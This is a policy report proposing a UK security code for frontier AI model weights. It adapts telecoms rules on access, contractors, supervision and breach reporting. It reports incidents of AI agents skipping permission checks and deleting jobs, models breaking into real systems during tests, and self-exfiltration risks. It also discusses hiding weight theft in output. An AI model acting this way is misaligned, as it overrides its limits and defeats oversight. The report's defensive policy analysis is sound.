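The UK code has one provision specifically on protecting model weights from disclosure, under which developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. It also has sensible general provisions on keeping an inventory, separating development systems from others, and checking suppliers. But the government wrote it as much for companies that install a chatbot as for those that train the most capable models, so it is too general to be the main source for a frontier code.

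Two phrases in the voluntary AI code would cause trouble in a binding text. The code uses "shall" to mark a requirement, whereas the telecoms Code uses it to mark a measure with only one workable solution. The voluntary code also lets companies that run AI systems take account of cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A frontier developer that ran its own model could use those words to justify ignoring harm to everyone else.

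The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a useful model. Companies that sign it commit to keeping a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, and to setting up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They must encrypt the weights in storage and transit, review at least every six months who and what has access to them, and run background checks on employees and contractors with access. They must also guard against a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage its own training. A company may replace most of these measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, much as a telecoms operator can depart from the UK telecoms security code if it explains why.

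The weakness is that each company chooses which attackers to defend against. The chapter does not name states, and covers them only as "other expected threat actors". A developer could therefore aim to stop criminals and insiders but not foreign intelligence services, although it would have to justify that choice to the EU's AI Office and explain how far its measures follow guidance such as RAND's. The Commission could not enforce the underlying duty until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it would respond.

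SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights, and to comply with it. The law sets no minimum level of security, and a developer can lower its own standard if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety policy to narrow the threats its security standard covers. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. SB 53 would apparently have allowed the change.

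A British code could take most of its measures from the EU chapter, but Parliament or ministers should name the attacker.

### What developers have achieved

Anthropic has published the clearest position. Its current protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a ban on unapproved programs, and limits on how much data can leave the network. Anthropic blacked out caveats about six of the ten without saying which. It has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell which controls work fully.

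Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to become harder. It is adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes legitimate access harder to abuse.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the security required at each capability level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development. One reason for the change was that a company might be unable to meet the higher security levels alone. RAND had judged that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. The new policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry.

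Google DeepMind takes a similar view of models that could automate AI research, recommending level 4 only if the whole field adopts it. For models that could greatly help cyber attackers, it recommends level 2, which is meant to stop only opportunistic professionals, though it accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in them. It argues that society could adapt to a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Other people would bear much of the damage if that judgement were wrong, so a regulator should review it.

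OpenAI's published security commitments now follow the law more directly. In May 2026, OpenAI released a document that matches its practices to SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026), and it keeps a separate framework for practices that go further. OpenAI would probably add a British code to that comparison, which is a reason to keep the code's terms close to the EU's where the requirements are the same.

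Independent judgements broadly agree with Anthropic's. The newsletter attacksurfaceai puts the leading companies at about SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry, that some developers have made no public commitments, and that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. The reviews the Financial Times described in December 2026 reached much the same conclusion about OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these judgements is as good as an inspection, because outside assessors rely heavily on what companies publish.

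If the leading companies are roughly at SL3, a code could require it immediately for every covered model. Requiring SL4 on the same day would probably put every developer in breach. Ministers could instead set a later date for SL4 and apply it first to models with the listed dangerous capabilities.

### Rewriting the measure on administrator access

The telecoms Code's task-by-task permissions for administrators suit occasional access, but an AI model's weights are in constant use. Computers load them to answer customers, and researchers need them to train the model further or study how it works. If a code for AI developers required a recorded task and a second person's approval each time anything read the weights, the service would stop.

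The rewritten measure therefore separates using a model from reading its weights:

A code could require developers to keep a register of every copy of a covered model's weights and delete copies they no longer need. Nobody would have permanent permission to read, copy or move the weights. Two authorised people would approve each permission for a recorded task and a fixed time, after which it would end automatically. Staff and customers who need only a model's answers would use a service that gives them no access to the weights. A program could load the weights without a new approval each time if the developer had tested and digitally signed it, nobody could alter it while it ran, and the developer limited and monitored the data leaving the computers it ran on. An AI agent would have its own account, with no more permissions than the person who started it, and would work only where the developer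 records its actions.

Subsection (2) is the telecoms rule with a second approval added. Subsections (3) and (4) are new and follow the draft SL5 standard, which allows only tested and signed programs to run on the machines that hold the weights. That standard goes further and cuts the whole network off from the outside world, which suits a company that uses its best models internally but makes it impossible to serve customers over the internet.

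The data limit in subsection (4) works because weights are very large and answers are small. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a research site can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief using the whole connection would need more than 11 days to copy them. A busy customer-facing service is much harder to protect. If it sends 20,000 answers a second, each of four kilobytes, it needs 80 megabytes a second, which is enough to copy the same weights in about three and a half hours.

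Someone stealing a model's weights could not use the whole connection without interrupting the service, so they would more likely hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. At 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about two weeks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's output meant to lengthen such a theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A code should require developers to monitor output but let the technical agency choose the method.

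Subsection (5) responds to an incident at Anthropic. The company was not logging one employee's AI use, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

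Banning interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights, as the SL5 draft does, would affect researchers most. Anyone studying a model's internal workings would have to submit a finished program for testing and signing. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers work freely on smaller models that the law does not cover and run only the final experiment on the covered one. Some discoveries come from exploring the strongest model directly, and those would take longer.

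### Rewriting the measure on outside contractors

In telecoms, an outside administrator is usually a specialist company that runs part of a network. The operator can control that company's accounts and monitor its activity. AI developers also have contractors who maintain computers, but many more of their contractors only use the models, to rate answers or run tests.

According to Anthropic's records, its human feedback contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models from May 2025 to April 2026 while the biological filters were off. Around 50,000 people worked on these tasks, and only the contractors' own companies had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

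Companies that test AI models pose a different risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, and attributes them to a misconfigured test environment at another organisation that let the models reach the internet.

> **Outside contractors**
>
> (1) The developer shall issue and control every account that a contractor's staff use to access an unreleased covered model, limit each account to the models the work requires, and be able to close it immediately.
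>
> (2) Contractors shall work with the developer's safeguards switched on. If the work requires weaker safeguards, the developer shall approve each person by name, for a fixed period, and keep full records.
>
> (3) Before a contractor tests a covered model with weaker safeguards, the developer shall check which outside systems the model could reach. If the test needs internet access, somebody who can stop the test shall watch it throughout.
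>
> (4) A contractor shall not hold a copy of the weights unless it is a host with its own duty to protect them. An authorised employee shall accompany contractors' staff who work on machines that store weights, and the developer shall record what the staff do.

Most of the 50,000 people can do their work with the filters on, so subsection (2) does not require individual approval for each of them, which would be too expensive.

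Subsection (3) does not ban internet access, because some tests need it. The subsection would have applied to the AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, which deliberately allowed internet access, if a contractor had run it. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets online. Live supervision might have ended those runs sooner, but automatic limits are also needed because an AI agent can do damage faster than a person can read what it is doing.

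Subsection (4) uses the SL5 draft's rule on escorts. A cloud company could not run a large data centre if every repair needed one of the developer's employees, so developers would have to keep weights in a small, separate part of the site. The UK's AI code relies on due diligence before a contract and an expectation that the supplier follows the code. That approach would be cheaper, but under it Anthropic would not have learned that a contractor's staff were using the wrong models.

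### The gap at the top of the scale

No government appears to have published a required baseline for defending model weights against the strongest states. The SL5 draft is the best candidate, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably spot malicious material planted in training data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a leading intelligence service.

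The British government already vets people for secret work, and could extend that vetting to the few dozen or few hundred employees who can reach a developer's model weights. It could also share intelligence about attackers, since governments have classified information that developers lack. Both measures would need the developer's cooperation and, for staff in California, American consent.

There is also little evidence that anyone can reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Chips are part of the difficulty. According to the SL5 draft, Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depend on the host computer's main processor for some protections, and commercial chip makers do not try to defend against physical attack. New hardware takes years to develop, so AI developers have to request it long before they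 need it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic, concluding that companies could already use proven technology to build highly secure sites for running models. But those sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is good evidence that a finished model with a few customers could be kept fairly secure, but weaker evidence about a laboratory where hundreds of people change models every day. There appears to be no public report of anyone building a full SL5 laboratory and letting a skilled team try to break in.

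Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much such security requirements would slow research. The SL5 draft would keep the machines that hold weights at a single site and use encrypted physical drives for large transfers between sites. The draft acknowledges that this could rule out training a model across several distant data centres. Applying RAND's top two security levels to research methods could restrict remote work, travel and ordinary communication. A day's delay for a security review is trivial in a three-month training run, but it would badly slow a researcher who tests several ideas a day.

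Google DeepMind's worry about innovation is therefore reasonable, and a developer that slowed down alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. But a rival that stole the developer's weights would also gain ground, and without measurements, ministers cannot tell which loss is larger. *After Mythos*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that government agencies and industry run a small secure pilot to test whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs. A British version could have researchers run the same experiments inside and outside a secure site and compare how long they take.

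The slowest work can start before the results are in. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the top level, by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A code could require them to start preparing now by choosing suitable buildings, ordering chips with the right protections, and beginning to vet staff. The decision to switch to SL5 could wait until ministers know what it would cost.

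## Supervising compliance

A regulator will have to check whether AI developers follow a code, and it will need legal powers to examine their systems. Ofcom has held such powers over telecoms companies since October 2022. It has relied mostly on written questions, so there is much less evidence about how well its inspection and testing powers work.

### From written questions to simulated attacks

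Section 105M makes supervision a standing duty, so Ofcom can act without waiting for an incident or a complaint. Ofcom starts with information notices, which are formal demands under section 135 of the Communications Act. A notice can cover a provider's plans as well as its present systems, and can require the provider to collect data it would not otherwise keep.

Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* describes how the regulator monitors compliance. Ofcom usually sends companies a draft information notice for comment, then gives them six months to answer. The first notice covered the companies' networks and some of the Code's measures, and three more followed at intervals of at least nine months. Ofcom now expects to send one notice a year and to concentrate on particular weaknesses. If written answers leave gaps, it holds meetings. It expects to demand a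 formal explanation of a departure from the Code only when it needs one to decide whether to take further action.

Under section 105N, Ofcom can assess a provider's compliance itself or hire somebody else to do it. The provider must cooperate and pay Ofcom's reasonable costs. Ofcom interprets cooperation to include not destroying documents or interfering with a test.

Section 105O adds the assessment notice, which can require a provider to:

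- run tests that Ofcom specifies, or arrange for an outsider to run them
- make staff available for interview
- let Ofcom's people into its premises to watch operations, examine equipment, and read and copy documents

Ofcom can order a test that risks causing a security compromise, a financial loss or damage to property, but only if the test uses techniques that a real attacker might use. This allows it to order a realistic attack on a live network.

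Providers have some protection. Ofcom can interview only staff who are willing, and it cannot enter homes. A notice normally cannot require action until the time for an appeal has run out. Section 105P lets Ofcom demand urgent action, but the provider can ask a court to lift the urgency requirement. Ofcom must also publish the number of times it has entered premises.

Ofcom runs a voluntary testing scheme, TBEST, alongside these powers. A company that takes part regularly is less likely to face compulsory tests. That is a good incentive, and an AI regulator could copy it.

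Ofcom listed assessment notices among the powers it had not used in the first two years. Its next report does not mention using one, but it announced inspections and targeted tests for the year ahead. The draft policy says an assessment notice need not mean Ofcom has become more worried about a company. An AI regulator should say the same from the start, so that developers do not treat inspections as accusations.

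### What Ofcom found

The second report covers October 2024 to September 2025. By the end of that period, Ofcom had assessed its 38 providers on 67 of the Code's 258 measures. Its third round of questions brought the total to about half of the measures, more than three years after the Code took effect. This is a slow way to learn what companies are doing, even though many of the remaining measures were not yet due.

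It found three weak areas. The numbers of companies in brackets are estimates from Ofcom's percentages.

| Weak area | Tier 1 (7 companies) | Tier 2 (31 companies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely to miss the dates for controls on who can access systems | Around 50% (3 or 4) | 10% (about 3) |
| Find proper security tests before signing a contract uneconomic or impractical | Over 50% (at least 4) | 25% (about 8) |
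| May not apply supplier checks properly when the supplier is itself a regulated telecoms company | Just under 50% (3) | 10% (about 3) |

The largest companies did worse in all three areas. They probably have more old systems and more suppliers, and the earliest measures were due a year earlier for them. Smaller companies may also have been less aware of their own shortcomings. Either way, an AI regulator should not assume that the biggest developers are the best protected.

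Some providers are late with access controls because they are building larger "strategic" systems that should meet several measures at once. This may be the better engineering choice, but accounts remain less well protected until the new system is ready. An AI regulator should accept such a delay only if the developer adopts a temporary control, such as requiring a second person's approval to read the model weights.

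The problem with supplier checks is the most likely to recur in AI. Some suppliers refused oversight, and some buyers trusted their suppliers too much, notably mobile brands that have no masts of their own and run on another operator's network. The AI duties proposed earlier bind cloud hosts as well as developers, so each could assume the regulator had already checked the other. The code should make clear that a developer must still check its host.

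Ofcom also found that companies were keeping better track of equipment its makers no longer support, and thought the Act had often made them do this more effectively than they otherwise would have. About half of the Tier 1 companies regularly tested whether they could restore their systems from backups, which goes beyond the Code. More than half of all 38 companies seemed to have strong multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, across their critical functions.

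Ofcom did not think the three weaknesses were serious enough to justify formal investigations. But it sent one provider a warning letter about the poor quality of its answers, which shows a limit of supervision by questionnaire.

### Are the networks any safer?

Most of these findings concern what companies told Ofcom about their own measures. They are good evidence that the Act has changed how companies organise security, but only indirect evidence that fewer intruders are getting in. Reports of cyber incidents have stayed very low, and Ofcom is unsure whether they reflect the true number of incidents.

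Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group that has spied on telecoms networks around the world, is the best argument that the measures matter. It exploited known software flaws and old equipment still in use, so a provider that followed the Code's advice on both would have been harder to attack. But when Ofcom talked to the major providers about the campaign, it found that some needed to get better at threat hunting (searching a network for intruders already inside), so a provider could meet most of its deadlines and still fail to detect an intrusion.

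An AI regulator would not learn much from counting thefts either, because they should be rare. Suppose five developers each have a 3% chance a year of having a model's weights stolen. The chance that none of them has a theft in five years is 47%. If better security cuts the yearly risk to 1%, that chance rises to 78%. A clean record is therefore less than twice as likely with good security as with poor security, and an undetected theft would also leave the record clean.

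Simulated thefts of dummy weights would show sooner whether a developer's security works. Testers could attempt one at each developer twice a year, and the regulator could record how far they got and how long the developer took to notice. Developers might prepare for the tests instead of for real attackers, so the testers should vary their methods and give as little warning as possible.

The government had until mid-November 2026 to review sections 1 to 13 of the Act, which created the security duties and Ofcom's powers to supervise compliance with them. In August it published a *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness* (2026) of those sections, open to anyone who had dealt with the Act, the Regulations or the Code. That left only three months to collect evidence and reach conclusions. Companies can describe what the Act cost them and what they changed, but few can know how many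 intrusions it prevented. Anyone drafting an AI law should check whether the review has appeared, and whether it uses test results or mainly opinions.

### Changing the powers for AI developers

Most of Ofcom's powers would work for AI developers with a few changes. Six months is too long to wait for a developer's answers, so an AI regulator should normally allow 30 days. The developer could ask for longer if it had to gather the information from scratch.

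The ban on entering homes is reasonable, but some engineers may be able to reach sensitive systems from home. The regulator could instead require the developer to bring in an engineer's work computer for inspection, or test the remote connection from outside.

Ofcom's interview power covers people involved in providing the network, which seems to leave out former staff, who may be more willing to talk. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes an October hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. A regulator should be able to hear former staff's evidence about security and put it to developers, both in private.

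An AI regulator would also have to limit what it collects, since files on every leading developer would be a better target for spies than the files of any one company. Ofcom can copy documents it finds on a telecoms provider's premises, but an AI regulator should usually read a developer's documents on site and take away only its conclusions.

Reading on site would also help with redactions. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Redaction may be sensible in a public document, but a regulator should see the whole text.

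Burnham suggested going further. One of the four AI safety principles he announced on 30 November was independent verification by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedded inspectors would notice within days a risky change that an annual questionnaire might miss for a year. The United States already keeps resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does, so the regulator should rotate them. Most developers keep their weights abroad, so Britain would need American consent to place inspectors at most of them.

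A clause on assessment could read as follows:

> **Assessing compliance.** (1) The regulator may require a developer to undergo and pay for tests that use techniques an attacker might use, including attempts to copy dummy weights. (2) A developer must answer an information notice within 30 days unless the regulator allows longer. (3) If the regulator reasonably believes that a covered model's weights are at immediate risk, it may require the developer to act at once. The developer may ask the High Court to suspend the requirement, but must comply until the court does so. (4) The regulator may interview any willing person who works or has worked for the developer or its contractors, without the developer present. (5) The regulator must not remove a copy of a developer's weights, and may remove other confidential material only if it cannot do its work on site.

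Subsection (3) is harsher than the rule in telecoms, where a company that receives an ordinary notice can wait until the time for an appeal has passed before complying. The difference is justified because a developer that wins its appeal can restart a system, but nobody can undo a theft. The word "immediate" should prevent the regulator from using this power for routine checks.

### Choosing a supervisor

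Britain has no regulator devoted to AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for it. They include Ofcom and the data protection and equality regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses this fragmentation as one of the problems with existing protections.

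The government has not chosen a body to supervise developers. In September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne only that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond. Four candidates stand out for supervising a security duty.

| Candidate | Expertise | Staff cleared for secret material | Independence from ministers | Trust of AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
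| Ofcom | Strong on telecoms security and on supervision; weaker on AI models | Already receives information from the security agencies, but would need more cleared staff | Strong | Mixed |
| NCSC | Strongest on state attackers | Yes, as part of GCHQ | Weak | Good as an adviser, probably poor as an enforcer |
| AI Security Institute | Strongest on AI models | Works with the security agencies; would probably need more cleared staff | Weak | Good, but voluntary |
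| New regulator | None at first | None at first | Strong if the law guarantees it | Unknown |

The NCSC knows the most about how intelligence services break into computers, but it should not be the regulator. Companies would probably stop confiding in it if it could fine them. American developers would also hesitate to give a list of their security flaws to an arm of GCHQ, whose other work includes collecting intelligence from foreign computers. The NCSC is also busy. Burnham said it received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

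The AI Security Institute has the opposite strengths. Its staff know the models and the people who build them, because developers have voluntarily let it test their systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is "not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. The missed test of Mythos 5.1 is strong evidence for the point about access. Voluntary cooperation also gives the institute no way to make a company act when they disagree about a model's safety.

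This is a strong argument for giving somebody legal powers, but a weaker one for giving them to the institute. Developers would probably send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend, and the institute would learn less. The institute is also part of the government. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) showed that its directors are willing to give ministers unwelcome advice. Burnham quoted their warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. But advising a minister is easier than fining a company whose investment the minister wants. The institute would also be judging developers' precautions a few months after models in one of its own tests had acted against real targets.

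That leaves Ofcom or a new body. Ofcom is independent and has several years' experience with these powers. A government witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the institute often speaks to Ofcom's representatives. Ofcom could probably start sooner than a new body.

But Ofcom would still have to hire people who understand AI, and its record suggests this takes time. As the Act went through Parliament, some critics doubted that Ofcom could find enough security specialists. Ofcom finished recruiting early in 2024, more than two years after the Act became law and over a year after the duties took effect. It still describes keeping skilled staff as a challenge, and AI specialists are likely to be harder to attract.

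The larger problem is that American platforms and politicians know Ofcom mainly as the regulator trying to make American websites obey British rules on online content. A request to inspect an American laboratory would be controversial anyway, and that dispute would make it more so.

A new regulator would start with a clean reputation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That remit is far broader than a security regulator needs. The supply chain includes every company that puts a chatbot on its website, and the committee was concerned with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

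Opponents also dislike the breadth of such proposals. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a peer who served in the last Conservative government opposing a single AI regulator. The peer wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. That makes sense for AI in medicine or banking, where the existing regulator understands the risks best. The case for it is much weaker here, because no existing regulator is responsible for protecting model weights and the new body would deal with only a handful of companies.

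A small body would not be expensive. If it employed 60 people at an average cost of £200,000 each per year, including offices and equipment, it would cost £12 million a year, or £1.5 million each if eight developers and hosts shared it. Recruiting the staff would be harder than funding them, since the developers they would supervise can offer much higher salaries.

On balance, a small new regulator with a narrow remit is the best choice. Ministers could appoint its head and start vetting staff while Parliament was still considering the bill, and staff could come on loan from Ofcom, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. The regulator should also take advice from the National Protective Security Authority, which advises on physical and personnel security. Ofcom noted that the first edition of the Code contained no explicit measures on either, and was still asking Tier 1 companies how they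 dealt with those risks. An AI regulator would need that expertise from the beginning, because one person in a meeting can give away a training method.

Ofcom would be the better choice if ministers doubted they could staff a new body within about a year of the law passing. They should then put the work in a separate division, with its own head and no role in online safety.

The regulator should be independent when it makes decisions about individual companies. The Commons committee rightly argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Ministers should set the level of security and the list of dangerous capabilities, and the regulator should decide whether a particular developer has met the standard.

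Finally, the law has to protect existing voluntary relationships with developers. The NCSC and the institute work together on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Both will learn things that a regulator would like to know. Developers would tell them less if they passed everything on, but if they passed on nothing, one part of the government could know about a theft while the regulator did not.

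> **Information given in confidence**
>
> (1) The technical agency and the AI Security Institute must not give the regulator information that a developer shared with them voluntarily, unless the developer agrees.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply if the information suggests that somebody has copied, or is about to copy, a covered model's weights, or that the developer has deliberately misled the regulator.
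>
> (3) The regulator may demand the same information directly from the developer.

Subsection (3) prevents a developer from keeping an awkward fact from the regulator by telling the institute first. The regulator would still have to know what to ask for, so the institute would know of some weaknesses that the regulator did not. That is a drawback, but losing developers' cooperation with the two bodies best able to help them would be worse.

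## Getting breaches reported

Inspections and questionnaires happen at intervals, so a regulator also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong in between. Telecoms providers have a legal duty to do this, under which they have reported hundreds of outages but very few intrusions.

### The duties to tell Ofcom and users

Under section 105K, a provider must inform Ofcom "as soon as reasonably practicable" of any security compromise that has a "significant effect" on the operation of its network or service. It must also report unauthorised access that leaves somebody able to cause such an effect later, which is known as pre-positioning. This could include an intruder taking over an engineer's account, even if they have not yet done anything with it.

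The UK Parliament listed four factors for judging whether an effect is significant: how long it lasts, how many users it affects, the size and location of the area affected, and how much it disrupts users' activities. Other factors can count, but they must relate to the operation of the network or service.

Section 105J requires providers to take reasonable steps to warn users, in plain language, of any significant risk of a compromise that could harm them, and to tell them how they can protect themselves and whom to contact. Because the duty concerns the risk of a compromise, it is less clear that a provider must tell users about one that is already over. In that case, Ofcom can use section 105L to tell users itself or direct the provider to do so. It can also inform other providers, telecoms regulators abroad, the EU's cyber security agency and, where this is in the public interest, the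 public.

### What companies reported

Between October 2024 and September 2025, Ofcom received 616 reports of outages and other faults with no malicious cause, and 9 reports of cyber incidents. The year before, it had received 1,518 and 8.

The fall in outage reports does not prove that networks became much more reliable. Providers are moving customers off the old copper telephone network, so a fault there now affects fewer people and more often falls below the reporting threshold. Some providers also changed the internal categories they use to decide which incidents to report to Ofcom. Providers say that real improvements also contributed to the fall.

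Six of the nine cyber reports came from Tier 1 companies and three from Tier 2. Ofcom thought four of the nine were probably below the reporting threshold, so the law required only about five, less than 1% of all the reports Ofcom received. Nine also looks low compared with the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure that the NCSC managed in the year to May 2026, although that figure covers every sector and is not limited to incidents that companies must report.

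Ofcom knew of no provider that had warned users during the year, and of none that should have. This is plausible, because most flaws never lead to an attack and Ofcom does not expect warnings about those. As a result, people drafting similar duties for AI developers have almost no practice under section 105J to learn from.

### Why quiet intrusions go unreported

Salt Typhoon carried out what Ofcom describes as an espionage sweep of 80 countries, and hit American telecoms networks particularly hard. Spies have good reason to keep a network running so they can listen to its calls, so this kind of intrusion can last for months without a customer noticing.

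Ofcom's published report, which is partly redacted, does not link any of the nine cyber reports to Salt Typhoon. A company with weak threat hunting may fail to report a foothold because it has not found it, and other companies may not realise that they have to report one. Ofcom found in its first report that providers were less aware of this part of the duty, although its *Guidance for communications providers and operators of essential services* (2023) lists an attacker's initial access among the things to report.

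A company may also decide not to report a breach because it believes its other defences would have stopped the intruder. Ofcom's *Annex 7 draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* would make a foothold reportable "however briefly" the attacker held it, even if several layers of defence remained. This will probably bring in some trivial reports, but a regulator would want to check the strength of the remaining defences for itself.

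### The thresholds Ofcom proposed

Ofcom's guidance defines "significant effect" with numerical thresholds, measured mainly in user-hours. A user-hour is one customer without service for one hour. In May 2026 Ofcom proposed lowering the threshold for the most serious class of incident, "critical", from 3 million user-hours to 1.5 million. An outage affecting 500,000 customers would become critical after three hours instead of six. The law firm CMS explains in *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026) that the change reflects some providers' smaller customer numbers.

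| Proposed class | Main numerical tests | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 1.5 million user-hours, 10 million users or 150 mobile sites | First notice usually within 3 hours, full report within 72 |
| Major | 250,000 user-hours | Full report within 72 hours |
| Moderate | Fewer user-hours, 25 mobile sites or one rural site | Monthly list |

A company would have to report an outage that met any of several size tests, such as 10,000 broadband customers losing service for eight hours. Outages that recur within four weeks would count together. Some incidents would be reportable whatever their size, including those that disrupt emergency calls or may be linked to a death. The duty in the Act would still cover an incident that had a significant effect but met none of Ofcom's thresholds.

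Two of the reasons for these changes matter for AI. Mobile operators had been using their own definitions of a "major service failure", which Ofcom thought had made reporting inconsistent. An AI law should therefore define a reportable incident itself rather than leave it to each developer's safety policy. Ofcom also wants to count mobile sites because, as Metricell's *Ofcom is changing how network incidents are reported* (2026) explains, an operator whose masts have failed cannot see how many customers would have been using them. Any reporting trigger for AI developers must likewise be something they can observe.

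Ofcom planned to publish its final decision in autumn 2026. Metricell noted on 2 September that the proposals were still pending. Ofcom does not appear to have published a decision by early December, so the 3 million threshold seems to remain in place.

Under the separate Network and Information Systems rules, Ofcom lowered its reporting thresholds after several outages that could have seriously affected essential services went unreported (TelecomLead's *Ofcom sets stricter rules for reporting network incidents*). An AI regulator should expect to have to correct its thresholds too.

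### A theft that interrupts nothing

If Parliament copied section 105K for AI developers and the regulator adopted Ofcom's proposed numbers, a developer whose chatbot failed for an hour with 2 million active users would have to call the regulator within about three hours. The failure would count as 2 million lost user-hours. If a spy copied the model's weights, customers would lose no service, so the theft would count as zero user-hours and would not be reportable however low the regulator set the threshold.

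The rule on footholds would catch some thefts incidentally, since an outsider who can reach the weights can often shut down the service as well. It would probably miss an employee whose account could read the weights but change nothing. Ofcom's draft guidance includes triggers that do not depend on disruption, such as a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, and it treats a significant cyber breach that needs urgent action as critical. But guidance cannot widen the duty in the Act, and a developer's lawyers could argue that copying a file does not affect the "operation" of a service.

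California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, which is too late to warn the first victims. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is better because it covers the theft itself, but it gives developers up to five days to make a first report.

A British clause could set the triggers as follows:

> **Duty to report model compromises**
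>
> (1) A developer must notify the regulator and the technical agency within 3 hours of learning, or having reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody has copied any part of a covered model's weights without permission.
>
> (2) A developer must notify them within 24 hours of discovering any of the following:
>
> (a) transfers of data out of a system holding the weights that the developer cannot explain and that exceed, over any four weeks, an amount set by the regulator;
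>
> (b) unauthorised access, however brief, to a system or account that somebody could use to reach the weights or approve access to them;
>
> (c) a gap in its records that prevents it from ruling out unauthorised copying;
>
> (d) the deliberate taking of confidential information that would help somebody build a similar model;
>
> (e) a covered model entering another person's system without consent, when nobody instructed it to.
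>
> (3) A full report must follow within 72 hours of the first notice.
>
> (4) A developer must send the regulator a monthly list of any other unauthorised use of an unreleased covered model.
>
> (5) These duties apply whether or not the compromise affects a service or its users.

The four-week total in (2)(a) adapts Ofcom's rule on repeated outages. A thief who took 69 gigabytes a day would stay under a daily limit of 100 gigabytes but copy a one-terabyte model in about two weeks. If the regulator set the four-week limit at 200 gigabytes, the thief would pass it on the third day, with most of the file still to copy. The limit works only on traffic that the developer can separate from its ordinary business, so detecting a theft hidden in answers to customers would require the output checks described earlier.

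Paragraph (2)(c) is meant for cases like the Anthropic agent that deleted computing jobs while nobody was logging its work. A developer without records cannot explain a transfer, and it should not benefit from having kept none. Paragraph (2)(d) would cover the recorder found at OpenAI, even if nobody established what it had captured. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission could not reach its weights, so their conduct would go in the monthly list.

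The regulator could probably handle the false alarms that developers would send it. If monitoring at each of eight developers flagged 300 unusual transfers a year and staff could explain 95% of them within a day, each developer would send 15 notices a year, for a total of 120. Ofcom received more than five times as many reports in its quietest year, though its reports were usually much simpler to assess. If developers sent far more than 120 notices, the regulator could raise the limit in (2)(a), but it should be slow to relax the rule on footholds.

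### Noticing the theft

When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company benefits from not looking for breaches. Parliament could instead run the deadline from when the developer ought to have known, but the developer and the regulator would then argue about hindsight in every case. It would be simpler to require developers to search for intruders at set intervals and have a board member sign a yearly statement of what they searched and what they found. At present Ofcom cannot tell whether nine cyber reports mean that few intruders got in or that few companies noticed. Signed statements would not settle that question, but when a company reported no breaches, the regulator would have a specific claim to test.

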